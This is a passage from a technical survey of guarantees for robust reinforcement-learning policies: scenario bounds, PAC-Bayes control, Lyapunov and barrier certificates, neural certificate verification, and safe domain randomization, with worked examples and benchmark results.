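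5. Certify the lowest of these N bounds, and calculate ε from N, γ and η.

Step 2 needs no guarantee because it doesn't use the verification environments. Schnitzer and colleagues tried two training methods. One merges the interval MDPs of the training environments, keeping the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound for each transition, and then computes the policy with the best worst-case performance. The other is robust meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to do well in the worst of the sampled environments.

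Their new theorem concerns step 5. The obvious proof would require all N lower bounds to be correct and then apply the basic scenario bound. With N = 300 and γ = 10⁻⁴, however, the guaranteed probability that all of them are correct is only

0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.970.

The 3% chance of at least one error already exceeds the 1% allowed in total, so no value of ε works. Sampling more environments at the same γ increases that chance.

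The theorem instead requires only K of the N lower bounds to be correct. The certified value c is the lowest of all N bounds, so it is at or below the true value in each of those K environments. At most N − K true values can then be below c, so c is no higher than the lowest true value left after discarding the N − K worst samples. The discarding bound therefore applies to c, even though nobody knows which lower bounds are wrong.

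Two things can still go wrong. More than N − K lower bounds may be incorrect, or the sample of environments may be unlucky. By the union bound it is enough that the two probabilities add up to η:

η equals the probability that more than N − K bounds are wrong, plus Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to N − K.

The first term comes from a binomial distribution with error probability γ. The analyst solves the equation for several values of K and keeps the smallest ε. This search needs no correction, because it doesn't involve the data. For N = 300, γ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.01, the results are:

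| K | Wrong bounds allowed | Chance of more than that | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.0296 | No solution |
| 299 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0221 |
| 298 | 2 | 0.000004 | 0.0277 |
| 297 | 3 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.0331 |

Allowing a single wrong bound removes almost all of the problem. Allowing more only raises ε.

The smallest ε is thus about 0.022, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues report 0.027. Their figure is valid, but their theorem gives a tighter one. It seems to come from using K = 298 and truncating 0.0277 to three decimals. The same explanation fits their figures for discarded samples, which are 0.052 for 5 discarded samples and 0.075 for 10. The best choice of K gives 0.048 and 0.071.

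A smaller γ would help more. At γ = 10⁻⁵, all 300 bounds are correct with probability 0.997, and K = 300 gives ε = 0.0164, close to the 0.0152 for fully known environments. The intervals, however, are about 10% wider.

### Six benchmarks

The experiments used 600 sampled environments per benchmark, half for training and half for verification, except that the Firewire protocol had 150 for verification. The program could process up to a million trajectories in each environment. In the table, the true worst value is the policy's lowest true value across the verification environments. Lower values are better in the Firewire and chain benchmarks, so there "worst" means highest and the certified value is an upper bound.

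| Benchmark | Measure | True worst value | Certified value | Reported ε | Violations in 1,000 fresh environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Probability of arrival | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 0.027 | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Probability of safe passage | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 0.027 | 0.4% |
| Firewire protocol | Probability of completion | 0.1946 | 0.1967 | 0.055 | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | Probability of arrival | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 0.027 | 0.4% |
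| Betting game | Expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.5% |
| Chain | Expected steps to the end | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.027 | 0.2% |

The certified values are all within about 1% of the true ones. Much of this precision comes from the volume of data. A million trajectories in each of 300 verification environments is 300 million flights, which is feasible only in simulation. The researchers also pooled the counts of transitions that share a parameter. An operator with a few hundred real flights a day would get much wider intervals and a lower certified value, although ε would stay the same.

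The reported ε is higher than the observed violation rates because it has to hold for 99 out of 100 samples, including unlucky ones, so it is a little unfair to call it loose by comparing the two. The observed rates are about what a typical sample of 300 environments should produce. If a policy's values vary continuously, a new environment has a 1 in 301 chance (0.33%) of being worse than all 300 sampled ones, whatever the policy and the distribution.

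When the researchers discarded the 5 worst samples, the drone's observed violation rate rose to 2.3%, below the bound of 5.2%. When they discarded 10, it rose to 5.7%, below the bound of 7.5%. Across the six benchmarks, discarding 10 samples gave observed rates between 2.6% and 8.1%. The highest rate was for Firewire, where the bound was 14.6%.

A policy can have a tight certificate and still perform badly. On the semi-autonomous vehicle benchmark, the policy from robust meta-reinforcement learning had a worst-case probability of arrival and a certified value of 0.0002, while the policy from merged intervals reached 0.7854. On the chain benchmark, the robust meta-reinforcement learning policy did better, needing 127.2 steps compared with 485.4 for the merged-interval policy. The certificates were accurate in all four cases, so a team could use them to decide which policy to reject, provided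 it divided the error budget between the candidates.

### One policy for all environments or one for each

Badings and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than it may first appear. They assume that the operator observes the weather each morning and computes a new policy for it, so they sample J*(θ), the best value achievable when θ is known, rather than J(π, θ), the value of a fixed policy π.

They applied this to a drone that should reach its target with probability at least 0.9. With 5,000 sampled weather conditions, all equally likely, they certified with 99.99% confidence that a suitable policy exists on at least 90.6% of days. When wind toward the north was twice as likely as in other directions, the figure fell to 77.0%. Such results help an engineer decide whether a drone design can do a job at all, but they don't cover a drone that can't measure the wind.

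Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, tested what happens when the operator does not measure the environment's parameters, θ. They computed the best drone policy for one sampled environment and ran it in another. The policy missed the certified level in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on the weather distribution, whereas the bound on this risk was 5.6% for an operator who knows θ.

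Their own method finds a single policy that needs no knowledge of θ in flight, but it assumes that the analyst fully knows the sampled models. The program searches for the policy with the highest worst-case value across 200 such models. It uses the same 200 models for the certificate, so the basic scenario bound doesn't apply.

A more recent scenario theorem fills the gap by counting support samples, which are the samples whose removal would change the solution. If only 5 of the 200 environments determine the policy, the other 195 act much like fresh tests that it passed. The more support samples there are, the higher the bound on the risk. In the drone model with uniform weather, the results were:

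| Method | Certified probability of success | Bound on the risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each known environment | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| One policy, method of Rickard and colleagues | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| One policy from merged intervals | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 |

The drone model differs from the one behind the 0.71 above, so the certified values aren't comparable. The error budget η was only 10⁻⁵, which raises the bounds on the risk but doesn't affect the certified values. Merging the intervals assumes the worst for every transition separately. As Rickard and colleagues note, the wind may push the drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. Their policy's certified value is three times as high, but it took almost 24 hours to compute, compared with four minutes for the merged intervals.

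A risk bound of 1 guarantees nothing, but the policy fell short in only 1.5% of fresh environments. The bound is so loose because the proof counts every sample that sets an endpoint of any interval as a support sample, and in a large model that can be nearly all of them. Schnitzer and colleagues also trained policies from merged intervals, but they certified a risk of 2.7% because they checked the policies on separate environments. In the setting of Rickard and colleagues, checking any finished policy on another 200 known environments would bound its risk at 5.6%. Reusing the training environments for certification makes sense mainly when new ones are hard to get.

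The support-sample theorem also assumes that the program has found the best policy and that this policy is unique, assumptions that aren't needed with a separate verification set. Rickard and colleagues give numerical evidence that their search converges but leave the full analysis to later work.

### Guaranteeing the average over environments

Another way to certify a policy on its training environments comes from supervised learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to examples will do on new ones. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats each environment as a training example and the policy's cost in it as the prediction error. Costs lie between 0 and 1. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

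The method certifies a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws the policy it will use. Before seeing any environment, the designer chooses a distribution P₀, called the prior. After seeing N environments, the program chooses another distribution P. With probability at least 1 − η over the sampled environments,

average cost of P in new environments ≤ average cost of P in the N environments + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/η)] / 2N ).

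KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. Moving all of P's weight to the policy that did best on 100 environments can fit those environments closely, but it increases the second term. Training therefore minimizes the whole right-hand side. Because the bound holds for every P at once, it needs no separate verification set.

In one experiment, the program could choose among 50 steering rules for a ground robot and started from a uniform prior. Moving all the weight to one rule would make the divergence ln 50, or about 3.9. With N = 100 and η = 0.01, the second term would be 0.24. Keeping weight on several good rules makes the divergence smaller, and the final certificate uses a sharper version of the inequality. It guaranteed an average success rate of 82.2%, while the true rate, estimated from tests in 100,000 environments, was about 91.3%. With 10,000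 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4%, and the true rate was about 91.7%.

The approach also works for neural networks, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. For a robot arm that picks up unfamiliar objects, Majumdar and colleagues trained on 2,000 objects and guaranteed an average success rate of 70.6%. They also certified a success rate of 88.6% for a small drone using 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, and the drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on real courses. Twenty flights are a weak check, since a drone with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in at least 18 of them about 9% of the time.

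Unlike the violation risk, an average reflects the severity of failures as well as their frequency. But a low average can still include a group of environments in which the policy nearly always fails. With 1,000 environments, the steering rules were guaranteed an average failure probability of at most 0.121. By Markov's inequality, up to 24.2% of environments could still have a failure probability of 0.5 or more. An operator who cares about each environment separately would learn more from a bound on the violation risk, while one who runs a large fleet and counts total losses may prefer the average.

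## The case for stability and safety proofs from control theory

The guarantees described so far quantify performance, for example as a success probability or an average reward. Someone who runs a robot arm next to people usually wants a simpler guarantee, such as that the arm never enters the space where those people stand.

Control theorists try to prove that something will never happen. They work with quantities that vary continuously, such as position, speed and temperature, so they prove things directly about the equations of motion instead of first dividing the world into a finite list of states. In the earlier ten-stage flight, a small margin at each stage was enough to ruin the certified value. But a proof that no single step can take the system out of a safe region holds for any number of steps, provided that disturbances have a known maximum size.

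### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Let x be the state, u the action and x′ = f(x, u, θ) the next state, with u = π(x). A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is zero at the target x*, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 and V(x′) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

V is roughly like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. Friction keeps draining the energy, so we know the pendulum must end up at rest without calculating its path. In continuous time, the last condition becomes dV/dt < 0. The stronger condition dV/dt ≤ −λV, with λ > 0, also guarantees that V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt).

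Far from the target, the motors are often too weak to keep V falling. The analyst therefore looks for a level c such that V falls throughout the region where V ≤ c. A system that starts in this region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. The region of attraction is the full set of starting states from which the system reaches its target, and the region V ≤ c is a certified part of it.

A barrier function B is at most c in every allowed starting state and above c in every unsafe state. The proof only has to show that no step goes from a state with B ≤ c to one with B > c. B does not have to decrease, so the system may keep moving around the safe region forever.

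As with the value tables of robust MDPs, checking a one-step inequality in every state gives a guarantee about whole runs, but here there are infinitely many states to check.

### A one-dimensional example

Take the system x′ = θx + u, where θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Without control, x grows whenever θ is above 1. The policy u = −kx gives

x′ = (θ − k)x.

With V = |x|, each step multiplies V by |θ − k|, so V falls whenever |θ − k| is below 1. This requires k > 0.2 at θ = 1.2 and k < 1.8 at θ = 0.8, so every k between 0.2 and 1.8 is stable for every allowed θ.

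| k | Factor at θ = 0.8 | Factor at θ = 1.2 | Largest size of x after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 70% |
| 1.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 100% |

The choice k = 1 is the most robust, since it shrinks x to at most a fifth of its size at every step.

Real motors have limited strength. If u can only lie between −1 and 1, the policy with k = 1 pushes at full strength once |x| exceeds 1. At θ = 1.2 and x > 1, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5, so the certified region is |x| < 5. No policy could have a larger certified region at θ = 1.2, because at x = 5 even full strength can't bring the state closer to zero.

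### Checking only the corners

The example needed calculations only at the two ends of the range of θ. This shortcut works when the change in V over one step is a convex function of θ, because a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. With several parameters, the change is largest at a corner of the parameter set.

In continuous time the condition is easy to meet. If the equations of motion are affine in θ, meaning that θ enters only through sums and constant multiples, then dV/dt is also affine in θ and therefore convex. A drone's acceleration depends on its mass m through 1/m, so the analyst can take 1/m as the parameter. In discrete time V itself should also be convex, as |x| and x² are.

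Without convexity, a system can be stable at every corner of the parameter range but unstable between them. For example, the state of the system x′ = (1.1 − 5(θ − 1)²)x shrinks by 10% per step at θ = 0.8 and θ = 1.2 but grows by 10% per step at θ = 1, much as a machine may shake only at a speed in the middle of its range.

All corners must also share one V, because stability at each corner does not guarantee stability between them. Suppose the state is a pair (x, y), which one corner sends to (4y, 0) and the other to (0, 4x). At either corner, the system reaches zero within two steps. Halfway between them, the next state is (2y, 2x), so the state doubles in size at every step.

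A shared V also protects against parameters that vary during a run, since V falls at each step whatever value θ takes. However, the number of corners can become a problem, growing from 8 for three independent intervals to 32,768 for 15.

### Small-gain and quadratic-constraint tests

Another approach separates what the engineer knows from what is uncertain. In the example, write θ = 1 + δ, with δ between −0.2 and 0.2. Then

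x′ = (1 − k)x + w, where w = δx.

The system is now a loop. The known part turns the signal w into x, and the uncertain part turns x back into w. The gain of each part is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares over the whole run. The uncertain part has a gain of 0.2. Starting from x = 0, the known part satisfies

size of x ≤ |1 − k| × (size of x) + size of w,

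so its gain is at most 1/(1 − |1 − k|) when |1 − k| < 1. The small-gain theorem says that the loop is stable if the product of the two gains is below 1. This gives |1 − k| < 0.8, which is again every k between 0.2 and 1.8.

The test is exact here but often loose elsewhere, because it uses only the size of the uncertain signal and ignores its direction. Suppose a neural network chooses u = −φ(x), and an analyst has shown that φ(x) always lies between 0.5x and 1.5x. A test that used only the fact that |φ(x)| is at most 1.5|x| would have to allow for a network that pushes the wrong way. A quadratic constraint keeps the missing information:

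(φ − 0.5x)(1.5x − φ) ≥ 0.

To prove stability, the analyst looks for a V and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that

V(x′) − V(x) + λ(φ − 0.5x)(1.5x − φ) < 0

for all x and φ that are not both zero. Whenever φ obeys the constraint, the λ term is zero or positive, so V must fall. V = x² and λ = 1.5 work at both θ = 0.8 and θ = 1.2, and the left-hand side is convex in θ, so they work for the entire range. In larger systems, finding V and λ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve at moderate sizes.

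An integral quadratic constraint only has to hold when summed over time. It can therefore describe properties of whole signals, such as how slowly an unknown parameter changes, and rule out some of the worst cases that a step-by-step constraint must allow.

These tests suit policies that are already trained, but *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) warns that the resulting guarantees can be poor. Ordinary training does not encourage a network to be easy to certify.

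### Stability built into the policy

*Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by making unstable actions impossible. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the designer wants x to at least halve at every step for any θ. At x = 1, the action must lie between −1.3 and −0.7. If the network proposes −0.2, a final layer replaces it with −0.7, the nearest allowed action.

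Their model is a linear system with an unknown disturbance w:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, where the size of w is at most the size of Cx + Du.

The disturbance can depend on the state and the action in any way, so it can also represent errors in the model. The method solves a semidefinite program to find a linear controller u = Kx and a quadratic V such that dV/dt ≤ −αV under every allowed disturbance. In each state, an action is allowed if it meets the same inequality. The set of allowed actions is never empty, because it contains Kx, and it is convex, so any action has exactly one nearest allowed action.

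Every setting of the network's weights now gives a stable policy, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the network, and the system stays stable during and after training.

The researchers tested the method in five simulated settings, including a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), a quadrotor and a small power grid. In one randomly generated system, the restricted policy had an average cost of 33, compared with 253 for the robust linear controller and 21 for the same learning algorithm without the restriction. When an adversary chose the disturbance, the unrestricted policy became unstable. The restricted policy stayed stable, as its certificate guarantees. The certificate does not limit the cost, however, which rose to 2,321, more than double the linear controller's 1,009. In the power grid, the corresponding costs were 8.91 and 0.99.

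### Neural certificates

A quadratic V is easy to find but can certify only an ellipsoid, which may be a small part of the region where the policy works. Polynomials of higher degree allow other shapes, but the standard method for finding them needs polynomial equations of motion and becomes slow as the number of state variables grows. Since about 2019 many researchers have used a neural network for V and trained it together with the policy. The usual procedure is a loop:

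1. A learner trains both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever one of the Lyapunov or barrier conditions fails.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its data and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, V is a certificate.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses typical settings. It starts training with 30,000 pairs of states and adds each counterexample to the data along with 20 slightly altered copies, so that the learner also corrects errors near the counterexample.

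*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes how surprisingly well an imprecise learner and a formal verifier work together. The proof's validity depends only on the verifier, so any method can generate the candidate certificate. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificates, and automated solvers or the proof checker Lean verify them.

The verifier has to establish an inequality at infinitely many points. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one leading program does this. The program breaks the policy, the equations of motion and V into simple operations, and bounds each operation above and below by linear functions. Combining these gives a linear lower bound on the quantity that must be positive, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate.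 If that minimum is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

A small example shows why linear bounds help. Suppose the program must prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too loose to prove this. But x² is never below its tangent at 0.5, which is x − 0.25. Substituting the tangent for x² cancels the x terms and leaves a lower bound of 0.05, which proves the claim without splitting the interval.

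In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied this verifier to systems of increasing size:

| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small systems, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof that the system settles close to its target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proof that the system settles close to its target | 21 hours |
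| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the system never leaves a certain region | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | A million simulated runs all converged | No proof |

The older solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours for the two-variable systems and gave no answer for the cart-pole. The certified regions were also larger than earlier ones. The cart-pole's was about 330 times as large as the previous best, mainly because the training method expands the region it works on and samples states both inside and outside the current estimate.

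The six-variable result is a barrier proof. The verifier checked only the thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, and showed that V falls everywhere in it. The quadrotor therefore cannot leave the region inside the shell, but the proof doesn't show that it ever reaches its target. In the 12-variable system, longer searches often still found counterexamples after training, so the simulated runs are evidence of a good policy, not proof.

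All of these systems have fixed, known parameters. Verifying the cart-pole at the four corners of a range for two uncertain parameters would take about three and a half days if each corner took as long as the original proof.

*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) does include uncertain parameters. It uses one function, V, to prove both stability and safety. V is zero at the goal, at most c in the safe states and above c in the unsafe ones. In every state, some single action must give dV/dt ≤ −λV at every corner of the parameter set. During operation, the controller finds such an action by solving a small optimization problem with one constraint per corner. For a model of a quadrotor with nine state variables and a mass between 1.0 and 1.5, this computation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for robust model-predictive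 control, a standard method that repeatedly plans several steps ahead.

However, the training enforces the inequality only at sampled states, and the researchers found small violations elsewhere. They cite a theory under which sparse violations do limited harm, but admit that good results do not replace rigorous verification. In a task with obstacles, their quadrotor reached its goal without a collision in 83% of trials, compared with 53% for the best version of model-predictive control. The method is useful, but a valid certificate would have ruled out collisions.

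The more recent *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) lets V depend on the parameters too, assuming that the controller can measure θ as it changes. V can then have a different shape for each θ, which makes it easier to find, but the proof must also account for changes in V caused by changes in θ, so it needs a limit on how fast θ can change. In a quadrotor model with six state variables and three changing wind forces, all of the million simulated runs from the estimated region converged. But in a search for counterexamples, about 1% of a million deliberately difficult samples violated the Lyapunov condition. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the condition to hold everywhere. Niloy and colleagues call their evaluation empirical and explain that existing verifiers do not directly support the region they would need to check, which is defined by a worst case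 over θ.

Some reinforcement-learning papers use "barrier certificate" for a statistical result. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs of a policy to fit two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one generous, each with a bound on the probability of a safety violation. For a simulated four-legged robot, further training on states between the boundaries lowered one bound from 0.11 to 0.09 and the other from 0.41 to 0.18. Such a result needs no equations of motion, but like the scenario bounds, it covers the conditions that produced the samples and doesn't rule out failure over a parameter range.

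### Turning a continuous system into an interval MDP

If noise has no maximum size, as with the normal distribution, "never" is usually impossible to prove, because a large enough gust will eventually come. The natural promise is then a probability of reaching the target safely within a given time. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, obtains such promises by translating a continuous system into an interval MDP. The system must be linear in its state and action, with matrices that are mixtures of a few known corner matrices. The method has five steps:

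1. Divide the state space into boxes. Each box becomes one state of the MDP.
2. Choose a set of target regions, one for each action. An action is available in a box only if the controller could steer every point of the box into the target region, assuming a typical value of θ and no noise.
3. Bound the error caused by assuming that value. The corners of the parameter set, the box and the set of allowed inputs are enough to enclose every possible error.
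4. Draw samples of the noise. Because of the error in step 3, each sample gives a small region of possible next states instead of a single point.
5. For each box, count the samples whose region lies entirely inside it and those whose region at least touches it. The first count gives a lower bound on the transition probability and the second an upper bound, after adding a margin for sampling error.

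For example, if 700 of 1,000 regions lie inside a box and 850 touch it, the probability interval runs from 0.70 to 0.85 before adding any statistical margin. More samples would shrink the margin but not the gap between 0.70 and 0.85, which comes from uncertainty about θ. Robust value iteration then finds a policy for the interval MDP, and the policy's certified probability also holds for the continuous system with the chosen confidence.

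Badings tested the method on a drone that moves along a line and whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The drone had to reach a target position within 12 steps without going too fast. With 480 boxes and 20,000 noise samples, the computation took about three seconds. In simulations, the certified probabilities held for every tested mass in the range and for some outside it. A version that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg produced false certificates, and the drone left the safe region when its true mass was 0.75 kg.

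The method handles noise of any distribution, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Twenty divisions per variable give 400 boxes for two variables and 64 million for six. Uncertain parameters add to the computation because they widen the regions of possible next states, which then overlap more boxes. In a heating problem with two variables per room, parameter uncertainty raised the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the running time from about five minutes to eight. Badings could handle six state variables when the parameters were known but only three when they were uncertain.

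The procedure also designs its own policy instead of certifying one produced by reinforcement learning. Badings suggests combining the two by learning a candidate policy and then verifying it. Parts of the method might extend to networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, because these networks are linear on each of many separate regions.

### When the model itself is wrong

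The standard objection is that all these proofs are about equations, and a real machine may not obey them. A parameter range covers wrong values of θ but not a wrong form of the equation. Suppose the one-dimensional system has a delay that nobody noticed, so that each action responds to the previous state:

x′ = θx − k × (previous x).

With k = 1, x now oscillates forever without shrinking, for any fixed θ in the range. The policy that was most robust to θ therefore has no tolerance for a one-step delay. The policy with k = 0.5, which was less robust to θ, remains stable.

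Dawson and colleagues agree that earlier learned certificates can fail when the real system differs from the training model, so they put the uncertain parameters into the proof. Their conditions also allow for an unknown disturbance of limited size, though the guarantee is then weaker. In the one-dimensional example with k = 1 and a disturbance of up to 0.4 per step, x no longer settles at zero, but it still ends up between −0.5 and 0.5, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5. They leave delays and errors in measuring the state to future work.

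A second reply is to include the model's range of validity in the proof. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, Donti and colleagues replaced the true equations with linear ones plus an error bound that holds only near the target. They then restricted the starting states to a smaller set, contained in a region V ≤ c that lies entirely where the bound holds. Since V always falls, the system stays in that region. Badings similarly proposes treating the error of a linear approximation as a bounded disturbance, and says the main challenge is calculating a set that contains the error.

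When nobody has reliable equations, engineers can learn them from data and include a bound on the learning error in the proof. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes this extension of the learner–verifier loop. To handle the delay, the engineer has to add the previous state to the description of the system and prove stability for the larger model. This is easy enough for one variable, but engineers will only do it if someone suspects the delay.

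## The case for training on varied simulations and testing the result

People who hold the fourth view train a policy in many varied simulations and then test it on the real machine, without a full certificate. They rely on the test because it includes every delay, even those nobody suspects.

They can also point to practical results. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained a walking policy for a real four-legged robot in about an hour on one graphics card. The researchers say that provably robust methods are hard to scale and usually force engineers to change how they train. The neural-certificate proof for the four-variable cart-pole took 21 hours, and there was no proof for the 12-variable quadrotor. A guarantee can also reduce performance, as it did in one of Donti and colleagues' tests.

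Domain randomization began with images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may look like just another variation. Others soon varied the physics as well. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites a robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation while varying friction and the objects' appearance.

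### Three training objectives

Plain domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average over the simulator's parameters:

maximize E[J(π, θ)], with θ drawn from a distribution ℙ.

A more cautious designer can draw N environments and maximize the lowest value among them:

maximize min over i of J(π, θᵢ).

The third objective lies between these two. It is the mean over the worst share α of environments, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

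maximize CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q_u du, with u running from 0 to α,

where q_u is the value that marks off the policy's worst share u of environments. As Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, note, α = 1 gives the average and α = 0 the worst case.

Suppose the drone's short route succeeds with probability 0.9 on nine days out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth, which is stormy, while the detour succeeds with probability 0.75 in any weather.

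| Objective | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.82 | 0.75 | Short route |
| Mean of the worst 50% | 0.74 | 0.75 | Detour |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 | Detour |
| Worst case | 0.10 | 0.75 | Detour |

For α of at least 0.1, the short route scores 0.9 − 0.08/α, so the preferred route changes at α ≈ 0.53. The mathematics doesn't determine which α is right. But CVaR does help when no policy can improve the worst case. Greenberg and colleagues mention medical treatments in which some deaths are unavoidable, so every policy has the same minimum and maximizing it doesn't help choose between them.

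None of the three objectives guarantees robustness, because training may settle on a poor policy and the sampled environments may not include those where the policy performs badly.

### Training on the hardest environments

In adversarial training, an opponent searches for environments where the current policy performs badly, and the policy then trains on them. Greenberg and colleagues describe work by Collins and colleagues (2020) as the max-min version of this idea. That work came from meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly to new tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning, the policy uses its experience in an unfamiliar environment to adjust its behavior.

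Greenberg and colleagues replaced the single worst task with CVaR over tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, CVaR usually refers to the worst runs. Changing the policy changes how likely those runs are, which can bias the estimated direction of improvement so badly that it points the wrong way. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this bias disappears when the worst share is a share of tasks, because a policy can't affect how often conditions such as storms occur.

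A second problem is that, with α = 0.05, the program throws away 95% of its simulated runs. The RoML algorithm instead learns which tasks give low returns and samples those more often, which can make training up to 1/α times as efficient. On several simulated robots, the version that discarded data failed to learn anything, while RoML consistently improved results on the hard tasks and, in some experiments, the average result too.

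Later work has added certificates or safety limits to this kind of training. Certificates matter because a policy trained for hard environments can still fail in them, as one of Schnitzer and colleagues' policies did on the vehicle benchmark.

### Simulator disagreement as a safety penalty

SPiDR adds a safety constraint to domain randomization. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 whenever a robot's joint comes too close to its limit. Let C(π, θ) be the expected discounted total cost. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping this total cost on the real robot within a budget d.

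Ordinary domain randomization can only keep the average simulated cost within the budget d. A small example by As and colleagues shows how this can fail. The policy chooses between two actions, and the riskier one earns more reward. In every simulator, the riskier action leads to a costly state with probability ½ + ε, exactly what the budget allows, so the trained policy takes it. In reality the probability is ½ + 2ε, which is over budget, while the safer action would have stayed within it. The simulators can be arbitrarily close to reality and the policy still exceeds the budget, though only slightly.

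How far over budget a policy can go depends on the mismatch:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C(π, θ)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) × E[D].

D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. L limits how fast the expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the factor is 99, so an average mismatch of 0.01 per step could add 0.99 units of cost.

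Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore runs n differently randomized simulators from the same state and action, and measures how much their predictions differ. Let v(s, a) be the variance of the predicted next state, summed over its components. The policy trains with the cost

c(s, a) + λ v(s, a),

so it learns to avoid states where the simulators disagree. In the one-dimensional system x′ = θx + u, with θ uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, the variance is about 0.013x². The penalty at x = 5 is 25 times the penalty at x = 1.

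The safety theorem says that if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term in every state, a policy that stays within budget in simulation also does so in reality. This follows directly from the inequality above. The harder question is whether λv is large enough. A second theorem states that, with high probability,

D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where ε now limits how far both reality and the individual simulators may lie from the simulators' average. The theorem also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, so v never gets close to zero. A large enough λ can then cover all four terms. But how large it must be depends on ε, and simulation can't reveal how far the simulators are from reality. The proof also uses a result for finitely many states, whereas a robot's positions and speeds are continuous.

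Disagreement among simulators measures only the errors that the designer thought to vary, so it misses the unsuspected delay from the previous section. With the policy u = −x, suppose x is now 0 and was 1 a step ago. Every simulator predicts that x stays at 0, so their disagreement is zero, but the real system acts on the old reading and moves to −1.

SPiDR stayed within budget on two real robots, a fast remote-controlled car tested with five trials per policy and a four-legged Unitree Go1 tested with ten. Ordinary domain randomization had stayed within budget in simulation but went far over it on both robots. SPiDR also did the car's task better, because the more aggressive domain-randomization policy overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial, while RAMU, an existing robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. That comparison is a little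 unfair to RAMU, which trained on a single simulator without randomization.

SPiDR also stayed within budget on all six simulated tasks, while ordinary domain randomization exceeded it on every one. In one task, the car trained with simple equations of motion and then drove in a simulator with tire forces and a detailed motor. Widening the randomized throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe in that task. Training with a budget of zero also failed on the real car. In the tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators per step, SPiDR needed only about eight, and the extra computing time was small.

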